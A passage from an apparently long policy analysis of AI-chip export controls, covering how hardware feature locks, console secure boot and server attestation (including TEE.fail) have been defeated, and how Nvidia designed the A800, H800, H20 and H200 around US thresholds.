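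*The Intel 12th Gen Core i9-12900K Review* (Cutress and Frumusanu, 2021) reported on 4 November that the first chips still contained the circuits for AVX-512. Owners soon found they could turn AVX-512 back on by disabling the efficient cores in the motherboard's settings.

Intel responded by telling motherboard makers to ship firmware with new microcode, the low-level code a processor loads when it starts. AVX-512 was available on one MSI board before the update and missing afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel BIOS Updates Officially Disable Alder Lake's AVX-512 Capabilities*. Hobbyists modified the firmware of other boards to bring it back, and MSI then released test firmware for one model that let owners choose older microcode, according to HotHardware's *Intel Starts Fusing Off AVX-512 In Alder Lake Silicon*. Some benchmarks ran substantially faster with AVX-512, according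 to Guru3D's *msi reintroduces support for avx 512 on alder lake cpus*, but owners had to disable the efficient cores to use it.

Fudzilla (2022) reported on 7 March, four months after Alder Lake launched, that Intel had decided to disable AVX-512 with fuses. Intel's *Is AVX-512 Fused Off on Alder Lake Client Products?* confirms that the company had left certain early desktop chips unfused and planned to fuse later ones. Nobody appears to have restored AVX-512 on a fused chip.

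Intel could also disable AVX-512 on many chips it had already sold, because operating systems can load new microcode too. A comment on Launchpad, the site where Ubuntu Linux users report bugs, links one loss of AVX-512 to a microcode update of May 2022 and points out that the release notes did not mention the change. Intel issued a security advisory with the same update, so an owner who refused the update to keep AVX-512 would also have missed its security fixes. Nvidia had no such leverage over miners, who could keep an old driver and lose little.

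### AMD's spare cores

AMD made its three-core Phenom II X3 processors from a four-core die with one core disabled. On 23 February 2009, the month the X3 710 went on sale, TechPowerUp's *Phenom II X3 Can be Unlocked to Phenom II X4?* reported that a Korean enthusiast had turned the fourth core back on just by changing a motherboard setting meant for overclocking. TechPowerUp later blamed "sloppy" BIOS coding and reported that a similar method enabled two disabled cores on the cheaper Athlon X2 7750.

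According to 3DTested's *Phenom II*, enabling the fourth core turned a $135 processor into the equivalent of a $190 one for some owners. The method did not work for everyone. HotHardware's *Phenom II X3 Triple to Quad-Core Mod Possible?* describes a failed attempt on an Asus board, and Guru3D's *Phenom II X3* found that it seemed to work only with certain production batches. Some processors that showed four cores were unstable.

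AMD disabled some cores because they were faulty and others to sell a cheaper product, and buyers could not tell which kind they had. No setting can repair a faulty core, so the real defects protected AMD's prices better than its firmware did. The same uncertainty applies to the CMP 170HX. Kate's results suggest that Nvidia cut down many good chips, but she tested only ten cards, and a chip can fall short of the A100's standard in ways her tests would not show.

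AMD does not seem to have blocked unlocking on processors it had already sold. The user walkthrough *easy guide to unlock amd phenom ii cpu asus m4a785td v evo* shows that a later Asus motherboard came with an unlocking option. Asus and MSI sold boards, not processors, and a board that could unlock disabled features was more attractive to buyers. AMD and Intel had left part of the enforcement to companies that gained from undoing it. An H100 lock would be less vulnerable to this problem because Nvidia signs the chip's firmware itself.

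### A check in the driver

Nvidia's virtualisation feature, vGPU, lets several virtual machines share one graphics card. Nvidia officially offered it only on some data-centre and professional cards, although gaming cards often had the same chip. According to the International Business Times, the driver used the card's identification number to determine whether to enable the feature.

A free tool released in early 2021 made the driver accept gaming cards. The first version of its description, *vgpu_unlock* (2021), dated 28 January, calls the restriction "only a software limitation". Open-IOV's *VGPU Unlock* names the programmer as Jonathan Johansson. The tool eventually covered most chips back to Nvidia's Maxwell generation of 2014, so the restriction had lasted for years on the oldest cards, perhaps because few owners had wanted the feature enough to look for a way round it.

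The tool restored the function, but the performance was not always good enough to be useful. One GTX 1080 owner in the forum thread *Unlock vGPU functionality for consumer grade GPUs* reported spending a whole night getting it working, called the performance "terrible" and started to undo the change after half an hour. The tool worked only on Linux with one type of virtual-machine software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack*. Nvidia could change the check in later drivers, but it could not make owners install them, and other programmers have maintained newer versions of the tool.

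### How long each limit lasted

| Limit | Where it sat | Time held | Cost of each further unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtualisation on Nvidia gaming cards | Driver | Years on the oldest cards | Almost nothing |
| Fourth core on AMD's Phenom II X3 | Motherboard firmware | Weeks at most | Risk of a faulty core |
| AVX-512 on early Alder Lake chips | Motherboard firmware and microcode | Almost no time | Loss of the efficient cores |
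| AVX-512 on later Alder Lake chips | Fuse | No known bypass | Not applicable |
| Multiply-add speed on the CMP 170HX | Signed firmware | About 2 years, then avoided | Changes to each program |
| Most memory and arithmetic on the CMP 170HX | Signed firmware | Under 5 years | Almost nothing |
| Remaining limits on the CMP 170HX | Fuses | Just over 5 years | 1 to 48 hours of work |

Limits deeper in the hardware generally lasted longer, but how long a lock lasted doesn't reliably show how strong it was. For most of its life, the CMP 170HX was not worth much effort to unlock. Once a memory shortage made its hidden memory valuable, attackers defeated both the firmware lock and the fuses within about five months of Pry's paper. A restricted AI chip would be worth attacking from its first day on sale.

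The famous cases are the ones in which somebody managed to switch the disabled features back on. Manufacturers fuse off parts of many chips, and the fuses that hold are not reported. None of these companies was trying to keep out a government laboratory, so the cases cannot show how well a lock built for that purpose would work.

The last column of the table matters more for export controls. Once CMP Unlocker existed, the thousandth card cost no more to unlock than the second. Unlocking a thousand cards with Kate's method would take 1,000 to 48,000 hours, and any cards she ruined would add to the cost. The time required supports Petrie's expectation that physical attacks would be hard to apply to thousands of chips, but Kate's work shows that one person can develop such an attack. She had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra design her circuit board, so the initial cost, F in the earlier formula, may be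 falling as well.

### Why makers keep limits reversible

A new chip design is expensive, and a manufacturer can't be sure how many good dies it will get or which products customers will want. If it makes one die with adjustable limits, it can wait to decide which products to sell. AMD could turn surplus four-core dies into three-core processors when a rival was winning sales at lower prices. In 2021, Nvidia could sell miners dies that it might have sold to data centres in another year.

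A manufacturer that disables a feature with a fuse cannot restore it on chips it has already sold. In March 2021 Nvidia decided to let owners of gaming cards assign a whole card to a virtual machine running Windows, which its driver had previously blocked. Kővágó (2021), in *NVIDIA has enabled GPU passthrough beta support for a Windows virtual machine*, installed the new driver, dated 30 March, and found that the function worked on a GTX 980, a card from 2014. If Nvidia had blocked the function with a fuse, it could have offered it only on new cards. A fuse would also have prevented Nvidia from lifting the mining limiter with an ordinary driver update, as it did in 2022.

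Leaks also cost the manufacturer little. Few owners will risk an expensive card on an unofficial tool, and companies that need the professional version usually want its warranty and support. Spending heavily on a lock that only a few hobbyists will break makes no commercial sense. A leak in an export lock would mostly harm the government's policy, not the manufacturer, which may even have sold an extra chip.

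Changes in the export rules give manufacturers another reason to avoid fuses. If Nvidia had met the October 2022 rule by fusing off some of a chip's links to other chips, it could not have restored those links when President Trump loosened the terms in December 2025.

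## How long locked hardware has held against its owner

A processor maker loses little when a hobbyist switches a disabled core back on, but a console maker earns money on each game sold, and an unlocked console can run copied games. Console makers therefore build locks that need to hold for years against owners who can take the machine apart. Makers of server processors sell a related protection, meant to stop whoever runs a server from reading or faking what happens inside it. How well these two protections have held is the closest existing test of an export lock.

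### The Nintendo Switch

Nintendo launched the Switch in March 2017 with Nvidia's Tegra X1 processor. About 13 months later, Silicon Republic's *Researcher finds ‘unpatchable’ vulnerability in Nintendo Switch consoles* (2018) reported a flaw that could let owners run any software on every Switch then on sale. Katherine Temkin, a member of the hacking group ReSwitched, had found it and warned Nvidia. She planned to withhold the full details until 15 June but released them in April after someone else made the flaw public, according to The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018).

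The flaw was a coding mistake in the permanent code that the processor runs first. Secure boot starts from this code, so every later check depends on it. Chip makers make the code permanent to stop attackers from changing it, but this also stopped Nvidia from correcting the mistake. Nintendo had already shipped around 15 million consoles, according to HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*. The attack could not be carried out over the internet because it required physical access to the console during startup, but owners had that access. The flaw also exposed secrets that Nvidia had burned into the chip's fuses.

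Nvidia could still fix new chips, because the factory can add small patches to the permanent code by blowing fuses. HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks* reported that consoles with the fix later reached shops. As with Nvidia's mining limiter, the fix reached only new units, and no update could close the hole in a Switch that had already left the factory.

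### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One held for much longer. It went on sale on 22 November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its start-up code for more than 12 years, until the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack at the RE//verse conference in early 2026. Hackers had broken its main rival, Sony's PlayStation 4, by 2016, according to Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release*.

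Hackers eventually broke the Xbox One's protections completely. According to a press account quoted by the security writer Schneier (2026) in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, an owner can now load unsigned software at every level and decrypt the console's games and firmware. The flaw is in permanent code, as it was in the Switch, so Microsoft cannot patch it.

The attack took far more work than the one on the Switch. Microsoft had kept the permanent code to only about 19 kilobytes of instructions and reviewed it heavily. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that Gaasedelen needed custom equipment and between 100,000 and several million restarts, and describes repeating the work as far beyond most development teams. Using his result requires soldering parts onto the console's main board, and it works only on the original model. Kotaku reported that the later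 Xbox One S and Xbox One X were still unbroken.

Twelve years is longer than any AI chip is likely to stay valuable, so the Xbox One is good evidence that a careful manufacturer can build a lock that lasts as long as it is needed. But the console may also have attracted fewer attackers than its rivals. Since 2016 Microsoft had let owners install their own apps and emulators (programs that run games for older machines) through an official developer mode. Kotaku repeats a YouTuber's suggestion that this removed most people's reason to break the lock. The buyer of a restricted AI chip would have no such alternative, unless the weaker chips that remain legal to buy were good enough.

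### TEE.fail

Intel and AMD build a trusted execution environment (TEE) into their server processors. It encrypts and isolates a customer's work so that the company running the server cannot read it or tamper with it, and it provides attestation, which lets the customer check this remotely. Nvidia's confidential mode for its AI chips requires an Intel or AMD processor with a TEE, and relies on the processor manufacturer's protection for data in the server's main memory (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

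In October 2025 *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company, showed that an owner could defeat this protection with equipment built for under $1,000 from parts available second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and an owner has both. Estimates of the time needed per machine range from three minutes to about 15. The lower figure comes from a press account quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), and the higher from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer whose company builds on the technology.

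The researchers extracted the key behind attestation from a fully updated Intel server, which let them sign false reports. According to the engineer's review, Intel's standard check gave its highest level of trust to a false report containing nonsensical measurements. The researchers also took signing keys from a program running inside the protected area of AMD's newest server processors, even though AMD had added a defence against earlier attacks of this type. The Intel processors had been on the market for less than two years and the AMD ones for about one.

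Because they could forge the Intel report, they could present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them pass Nvidia's check without breaking its chip, while running the work with no protection. An attestation scheme for AI chips therefore also has to prove that the chip providing the attestation is the one doing the work, and Nvidia's scheme relied on Intel's processor for that.

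### What the makers promise

Neither Intel nor AMD treated the result as a defect. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, and repeats that Intel's protection does not extend to physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Nvidia's white paper, published two months before the attack, lists "basic physical attacks" among the threats its confidential mode should stop, including devices that listen in on a server's memory, and excludes only "sophisticated" ones. Nvidia's goal therefore depended on protection that Intel and AMD had already said they did not offer.

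Schneier objects that such features are supposed to guard against physical access. The makers have a reasonable answer for their usual customers. A bank that rents servers from Google can rely on Google's armed guards and biometric locks to keep an attacker with a briefcase away from the machines. In export enforcement, though, the attacker owns the building, so guards and locks offer no such protection.

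AMD sometimes fixes weaknesses it has not promised to protect against. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes updates from December 2025 against another attack that needs physical access, which the company also considers out of scope. A similar fix for TEE.fail may not be possible on existing hardware. Intel told the researchers that no update to a processor's low-level code could change how it encrypts memory, so existing processors will remain vulnerable for as long as they are used.

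Some blockchain networks had been using TEEs in roughly the way export enforcement would. Strangers ran the servers on their own premises, and the network trusted the servers because their attestations were valid. After the researchers disclosed the attack, several of these networks began checking that servers were in a known cloud provider's data centre, or accepting only listed processors in places known to be secure. Intel has also published a method for data-centre operators to sign a statement that they control a particular processor. These remedies depend on a trustworthy custodian for the machine. A smuggler's data centre has no such custodian, and a regulator who could already be sure of the custodian would have less need for the lock.

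### Attacks by hand and attacks that copy

In the formula F/n + c, Gaasedelen's years of expertise belong to F and the soldering on each console belongs to c. The c term matters most to an evader with thousands of chips. The fuse attack on Nvidia's CMP 170HX took 1 to 48 hours per card, and at that rate unlocking 10,000 cards would occupy about 5 to 240 people full-time for a year.

TEE.fail can be much easier to repeat. Chuang and colleagues needed to attack only one Intel server, since the extracted key can sign false reports for any other machine. How many machines one key can cover depends on what the verifier checks. If it accepts any genuine processor, one stolen key can serve a whole data centre. If it keeps a register of machines and requires a separate answer from each, it can detect one identity being used a thousand times, and the evader has to extract a key from every server.

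Having to repeat an attack by hand might not stop the owner, because it is not always expensive. Nvidia's H100 servers typically hold eight chips, so 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers. At 15 minutes a server, and assuming one key per server is enough, the work would take one person about 310 hours, or eight weeks.

A register helps even less when the flaw is in software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, launched in 2021, without a physical attack. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that each processor has its own secret, so a secret stolen from one chip does not work for the others. But an owner can run the same program on all of his machines at almost no extra cost, and each will then appear under its own genuine identity. AMD has patched the flaw that gave initial access, but an owner who already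 has the secret can forge a report for any firmware version, including the patched one.

Timed location checks and operating licences would both need secrets that the owner cannot extract or bypass in this way. That requires code with no serious mistakes, and Nvidia made one in the small piece of permanent code that the Switch depended on.

Ansari divides attackers into three groups and sets a different standard for each. Companies trying to avoid costs or reporting duties will mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks, and he thinks signed firmware and proper secure boot can deal with these attacks. Well-funded groups outside government can physically attack selected chips with commercially available tools. Governments have laboratories that can open a chip and edit or probe its circuits, but Ansari argues that doing this to thousands of chips is economically implausible even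 for them. He worries more that a government could plant a back door during design, packaging or manufacture, which would affect an entire production run.

His argument about laboratory work is convincing, but it covers only the most laborious physical attacks. TEE.fail needed neither a laboratory nor a government. But it exploited the server's main memory, which sits in removable modules. Nvidia seals the H100's own memory into the same package as the processor, so a lock contained entirely within the AI chip would not automatically have the same weakness. It would still have to withstand attacks like the one on the CMP 170HX, which uses the same die as Nvidia's A100.

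### Seals instead of armour

A determined government can probably open any single chip, so Ansari would settle for tamper-evident hardware, on which an attack leaves traces inspectors can find. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It combines records of declared material with site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images, so no single seal has to be unbreakable.

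Others want the hardware itself to respond to tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds the AI chip and a second processor that checks the chip's behaviour. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. This needs no inspector, but it is harder to build. The enclosure has to let out a lot of heat, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns of major technical challenges in making AI chips tamper-proof. A false alarm could also destroy an honest customer's chip.

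*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes tamper-evident enclosures as useful where inspectors can reach the chips and where misuse does not have to stop immediately. The second condition matters because a seal does not slow the chip down. If inspectors come once a year, an owner could break the seals the day after a visit and train models for months before anyone noticed.

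Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an owner has altered a fraction f of his chips and inspectors pick k at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 1% of the chips altered, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of detection, whether the site holds 10,000 or 100,000 chips. With 0.1% altered, the chance falls to 26%, but ten altered chips out of 10,000 would not help anyone train a leading model.

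The calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete list of the chips, can examine any they choose, and can reliably tell a broken seal from ordinary wear. It also assumes that the owner faces consequences if they find a broken seal. Ansari considers site inspections possible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. He also cites a framework for auditing AI developers. Its strictest level includes short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample hardware, but the framework's designers do not consider that level feasible yet.

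The IAEA inspects countries with their consent. The United States could get similar consent for chips it exports under licence by making inspection a condition of the sale. China has not agreed to let American inspectors look for smuggled chips, and those chips would be missing from the list the inspectors sample from.

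## Chips designed to fit under the rules: A800, H800, H20 and H200

Unlike the locks described so far, an export threshold can lose its effect without anyone tampering with a chip, because the manufacturer can design a product that stays just under it. Nvidia did this legally after the October 2022 rule and again after the October 2023 rule. The US government later restricted the second design, reversed that decision within three months, and then agreed to license a much more powerful chip.

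### The two conditions of 2022

BIS's October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that met thresholds for both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Processing power had to be at least 4,800 on an early version of the TPP measure. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the speed threshold as 600 gigabytes a second, totalled over all inputs and outputs in both directions except the chip's connection to its memory.

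These limits closely matched Nvidia's A100. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with links of 600 gigabytes a second. Its processing power is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, which was 4% over the limit, and its link speed was exactly at the limit. The newer H100 was far above both limits, with processing power of 15,832 and links of 900 gigabytes a second.

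A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia had to lower just one number. Getting the H100 under the limit on processing power would have meant giving up about 70% of its speed, so Nvidia slowed the links instead. The A800 and H800 kept the processing power of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. The H800's links ran at 400 gigabytes a second (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*).

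BIS had a good reason to consider the speed of the links between chips, because slow links leave chips idle during a large training run until results arrive from other chips. The H800's value therefore depended on how much of this idle time engineers could avoid.

### How DeepSeek worked within the narrower links

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Each server held eight chips joined by NVLink, a connection that Nvidia had slowed down for China. InfiniBand, a slower network, connected the servers.

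V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only eight of them, plus an additional expert that handles every token. It therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Zhao and colleagues put the training computation at about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

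This design reduces the amount of arithmetic, which the H800 could do as fast as an H100, but requires a lot of communication between chips, at which the H800 was slower. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so data had to travel constantly between them, and communication took about as long as computation.

The engineers first reduced the traffic by limiting each token to experts in at most four servers. The token's data crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside. DeepSeek put NVLink's speed at 160 gigabytes a second, 3.2 times InfiniBand's 50. The engineers also halved the size of the data sent to the experts by using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, but they kept 16 bits for the results coming back.

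They hid most of the remaining delay by having each chip compute on one batch of data while another batch was in transit. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, to manage this traffic. A rough calculation shows why this was worthwhile. If communication and computation take equally long, a job that does them one after the other takes twice as long as the computation alone. If the communication is completely hidden but 15% of the chip is busy moving data, the job takes about 1.18 times as long. DeepSeek still thought this use of processing units was wasteful and asked chip makers to build separate hardware for managing the traffic.

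DeepSeek's software made the H800's reduced link speed matter less, but it did not remove the limit. Because DeepSeek published its methods, other H800 owners could copy them without repeating all the research.

It is hard to tell how much of this work the export rule made necessary. InfiniBand was the tightest bottleneck, and a cluster of H100s with the same network cards would have had it too. Slow NVLink slows training more when engineers split a single matrix multiplication across several chips, because the chips must constantly exchange partial results. DeepSeek saved enough memory elsewhere to train V3 without this technique. Zhao and colleagues report that it also fitted eight network cards to each server to make up for the slower NVLink.

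DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, more than a year after BIS restricted the H800. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says the chip was freely on sale for nearly seven months. That was long enough for DeepSeek to buy what it needed, and the restriction did not affect chips already in its data centre.

### The 2023 rule and the H20

BIS rewrote the test in October 2023, saying it had learned that chips outside the rule could train AI models nearly as well as those it covered. It announced in a press release that it was removing "interconnect bandwidth", the speed of a chip's links to other chips, as a criterion. (In a reply to a public comment, printed with the rule, BIS said it had kept the criterion, but the new thresholds do not include it.) Dropping the criterion made the rule stricter, because slow links no longer exempted a powerful chip. The A800 and H800 now needed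 licences because of their processing power alone.

The new rule also had a lower tier for less powerful data-centre chips. A chip that wasn't powerful or dense enough for the strictest category fell into this tier if it had either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship such chips to China without a licence, but they had to notify BIS and give it 25 days to object.

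Nvidia designed the H20 to stay out of this tier too. The H100 is up to 6.69 times as fast as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Dividing the H100's TPP of 15,832 by 6.69 gives the H20 a TPP of about 2,370, 1% under the limit of 2,400. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, so its performance density is 2,370 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which is below 3.2. BIS no longer counted link speed, so Nvidia did not need to slow the links.

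The density test did stop Nvidia from saving money by making a smaller die. A chip with a TPP of 2,370 needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon to stay below a density of 3.2. Each H20 used as much silicon as an H100 but did only 15% as much arithmetic.

### Why the slower chip can be faster

TPP does not measure memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the usual H100, with 96 gigabytes instead of 80. The Institute for Progress says the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which means running a model after it has been trained.

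To generate one token, a chip has to read all of the model's active parameters from memory and perform about two operations with each. For a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, the reading takes 21 milliseconds on an H100, whose memory delivers about 3,300 gigabytes a second. The arithmetic takes only 0.07 milliseconds on an H100 and 0.47 on an H20, so the H20's slower arithmetic hardly matters. If its memory is 20% faster, the H20 produces the token in about 18 milliseconds.

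The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many users at once. A chip can then read the parameters once for the whole group, but it must do the arithmetic separately for each user. In this example the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 users. The crossover varies in practice, partly because the chip must also read data from each user's conversation. The H20 is also much slower at reading long prompts and at training, since both involve processing many tokens together. The 20% figure therefore applies only to some kinds of inference.

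Those kinds of inference had become more important by 2025. The Institute for Progress pointed out that developers now used inference to produce training data and to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Newer models also did much more computation before answering. The institute recommended adding memory speed to the export thresholds.

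### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

In November 2024 the Chinese internet company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 52 billion active parameters. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) report in *Whack-a-Chip* that Tencent, in notes published with the model, said it was trained on H20s. They argue that better software let a Chinese company train a leading model on chips the United States allowed it to buy.

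They also examined the training code. It used Nvidia's communication software and a feature that Nvidia offers only on its data-centre chips, but nothing in it showed whether those chips were H20s rather than A100s or H100s. The claim therefore depends on Tencent's notes, which are fairly credible because Tencent had openly named the restricted A100 as the chip behind another of its models that year.

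Tencent used standard methods. It stored many of the numbers in 16 bits and split the model's parameters and other training data across chips so that no single chip had to hold everything. Gupta and colleagues think the H20's large memory was particularly helpful, since splitting a model over more chips requires more communication between them.

But they overstate how close the H20 is to the H100 when they say it has "three-quarters" of the performance. The H20 has less than one-sixth of the H100's peak arithmetic performance, which matters most for training. Hunyuan-Large shows that a rich company can train a strong model on slow chips if it has enough of them. Training the same model on H100s would have taken fewer chips or less time.

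Using so many chips together may have broken a separate BIS rule, which forbids exports to China for use in a "supercomputer". BIS defines this as a system capable of 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. The Institute for Progress calculates that about 2,700 H20s reach this limit, and that a system below it would have needed at least four months to train Tencent's Hunyuan-Large. It concludes that Tencent probably broke the rule, and that DeepSeek's cluster probably did too. The conclusion about Tencent is an inference, because the company has not disclosed how long the training took.

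Nvidia could therefore legally sell one H20 to Tencent, but not thousands that it knew would go into one large machine. BIS can easily check the chip threshold from a data sheet, but to enforce the limit on the machine, it needs to know what the customer builds after delivery.

### A ban that lasted three months

By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had more than 1.3 million H20s on order, worth over $16 billion, according to the Institute for Progress. Measured by TPP, that is about 194,000 H100-equivalents, though they would match more H100s than that at inference. The institute urged BIS to stop the shipments under the supercomputer rule. Soon afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The government had imposed the requirement by notifying Nvidia directly, without changing the published thresholds.

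In July the government changed course. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reported that Nvidia said officials had assured it of licences for the H20, and that AMD, its main American rival, had received similar assurances for its MI308. The decision came during a trade truce in which China agreed to sell more rare-earth minerals. US officials had insisted that the H20 was not part of the talks, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then called the restriction a "negotiating chip".

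By August the government had also arranged to take a share of the two companies' revenue from these sales. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House of Representatives committee on China, objected that this would give the government a financial reason to grant licences, according to Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025). The White House replied that it could both raise money and protect national security.

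### The H200

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China, with 25% going to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Nvidia had not cut down the H200 to comply with any export rule. The chip has more and faster memory than the H100 and the same processing power, so its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times the H20's.

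| Chip | TPP | What Nvidia reduced | Terms of sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | Links | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | Links | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | About 2,370 | Arithmetic | No licence needed until April 2025; licences promised from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | Nothing | Licences considered case by case from January 2026 |

The rule that put the announcement into effect covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to BIS. This time BIS set the threshold to fit existing chips. The MI325X does arithmetic at the same speed as AMD's earlier MI300X, which Blablová and Rahman list at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives a TPP of 20,912, just under the new threshold. BIS also started to count memory speed, which here helps decide which chips get a more favourable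 review, not which need a licence.

An exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer screens its customers, show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and show that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The more favourable review applies only to chips shipped from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse applications to send the same chips to China from a third country, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

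H200s bound for China therefore travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects its 25% as a tariff, and then back across the Pacific. *Export Controls*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this arrangement and notes that it gives Nvidia a reason to prefer American customers. The arrangement also brings every licensed chip through the United States, where officials can inspect it, which no earlier rule had done.

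### Approved and delivered

Nvidia told Chinese customers in December 2025 that it hoped to deliver the first H200s by mid-February, starting with 40,000 to 80,000 chips from existing stock, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). But in January 2026, CSIS writes, Chinese customs officials told agents that the H200 was "not permitted" to enter the country, and the government told technology companies to stop ordering it. The government later let a handful of companies import some, while informally steering buyers towards Chinese chips.

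The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that the Commerce Department had still approved 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together, these four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and all are on a Pentagon list of companies that it says have links to the Chinese military.

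Hardly any of these chips seem to have arrived. In May about ten companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received one. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun, but only in very small numbers. Nvidia has since said that it stopped shipping the H200 to China.

Each H200 counts as at least one H100-equivalent, so delivering every approved chip would have given Chinese companies more than four times the processing power of the H20 order that Washington halted in April 2025. Counting approvals as deliveries would therefore greatly overestimate China's supply. The approvals still show how much the United States was willing to sell. In early 2026, the Chinese government did more than American law to keep the chips out.

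### Whether to sell a weaker chip

Gupta and colleagues see chips like the H20 as the predictable result of a numerical threshold. Chipmakers want to sell in China, so they build chips that fall just under the threshold, and Chinese developers improve their software until the permitted chip is good enough. Nvidia also built a gaming card, the RTX 4090 D, to fit under the limit. Gupta and colleagues recommend moving away from broad hardware controls and focusing on specific harmful uses of AI.

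The Institute for Progress accepts much of the same evidence but wants faster and better rules. It notes that the H800 and H20 were still weaker than the chips Nvidia sold to Americans, and that DeepSeek's chief executive said his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. This seems a fair reading of the DeepSeek case. V3 shows that the link limit was a poor restriction, since engineers could work around most of it. Limiting arithmetic speed slows training more, because software can reduce the arithmetic a model needs but cannot push a chip past its peak speed.

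Supporters of sales argue that legal American chips keep Chinese companies from switching to domestic ones. Trump said that H200 sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang blamed the controls for the rise of Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. Kessler expected sales under controlled conditions to "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to BIS.

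In the short run, this argument depends on whether Huawei has unsold chips. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, each Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power rather than replacing a Huawei chip. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B processors in 2024, while roughly a million Nvidia chips, mostly H800s and H20s, legally reached China. They think Chinese production is limited mainly by poor manufacturing equipment. At SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, fewer than half of the chips work, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC.

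The argument is stronger over a longer period, because more customers would give Huawei the money and experience to improve its software, which Chinese developers complain is unstable and poorly documented. But the Chinese government evidently agrees, because it is blocking the imports that would keep its companies dependent on Nvidia.

A legal chip might also reduce smuggling, since few buyers will pay a smuggler for something they can order with a warranty. This works only if the legal chip suits the buyer's purpose. The H20 is a good substitute for more powerful chips when running models for a small number of users, but not when training them. According to Blablová and Rahman, smugglers probably still brought in tens of thousands of more powerful Nvidia chips in 2024, when the H20 was freely available. The H200 would satisfy many more of those buyers, but selling it would give them most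 of what the controls are supposed to withhold.

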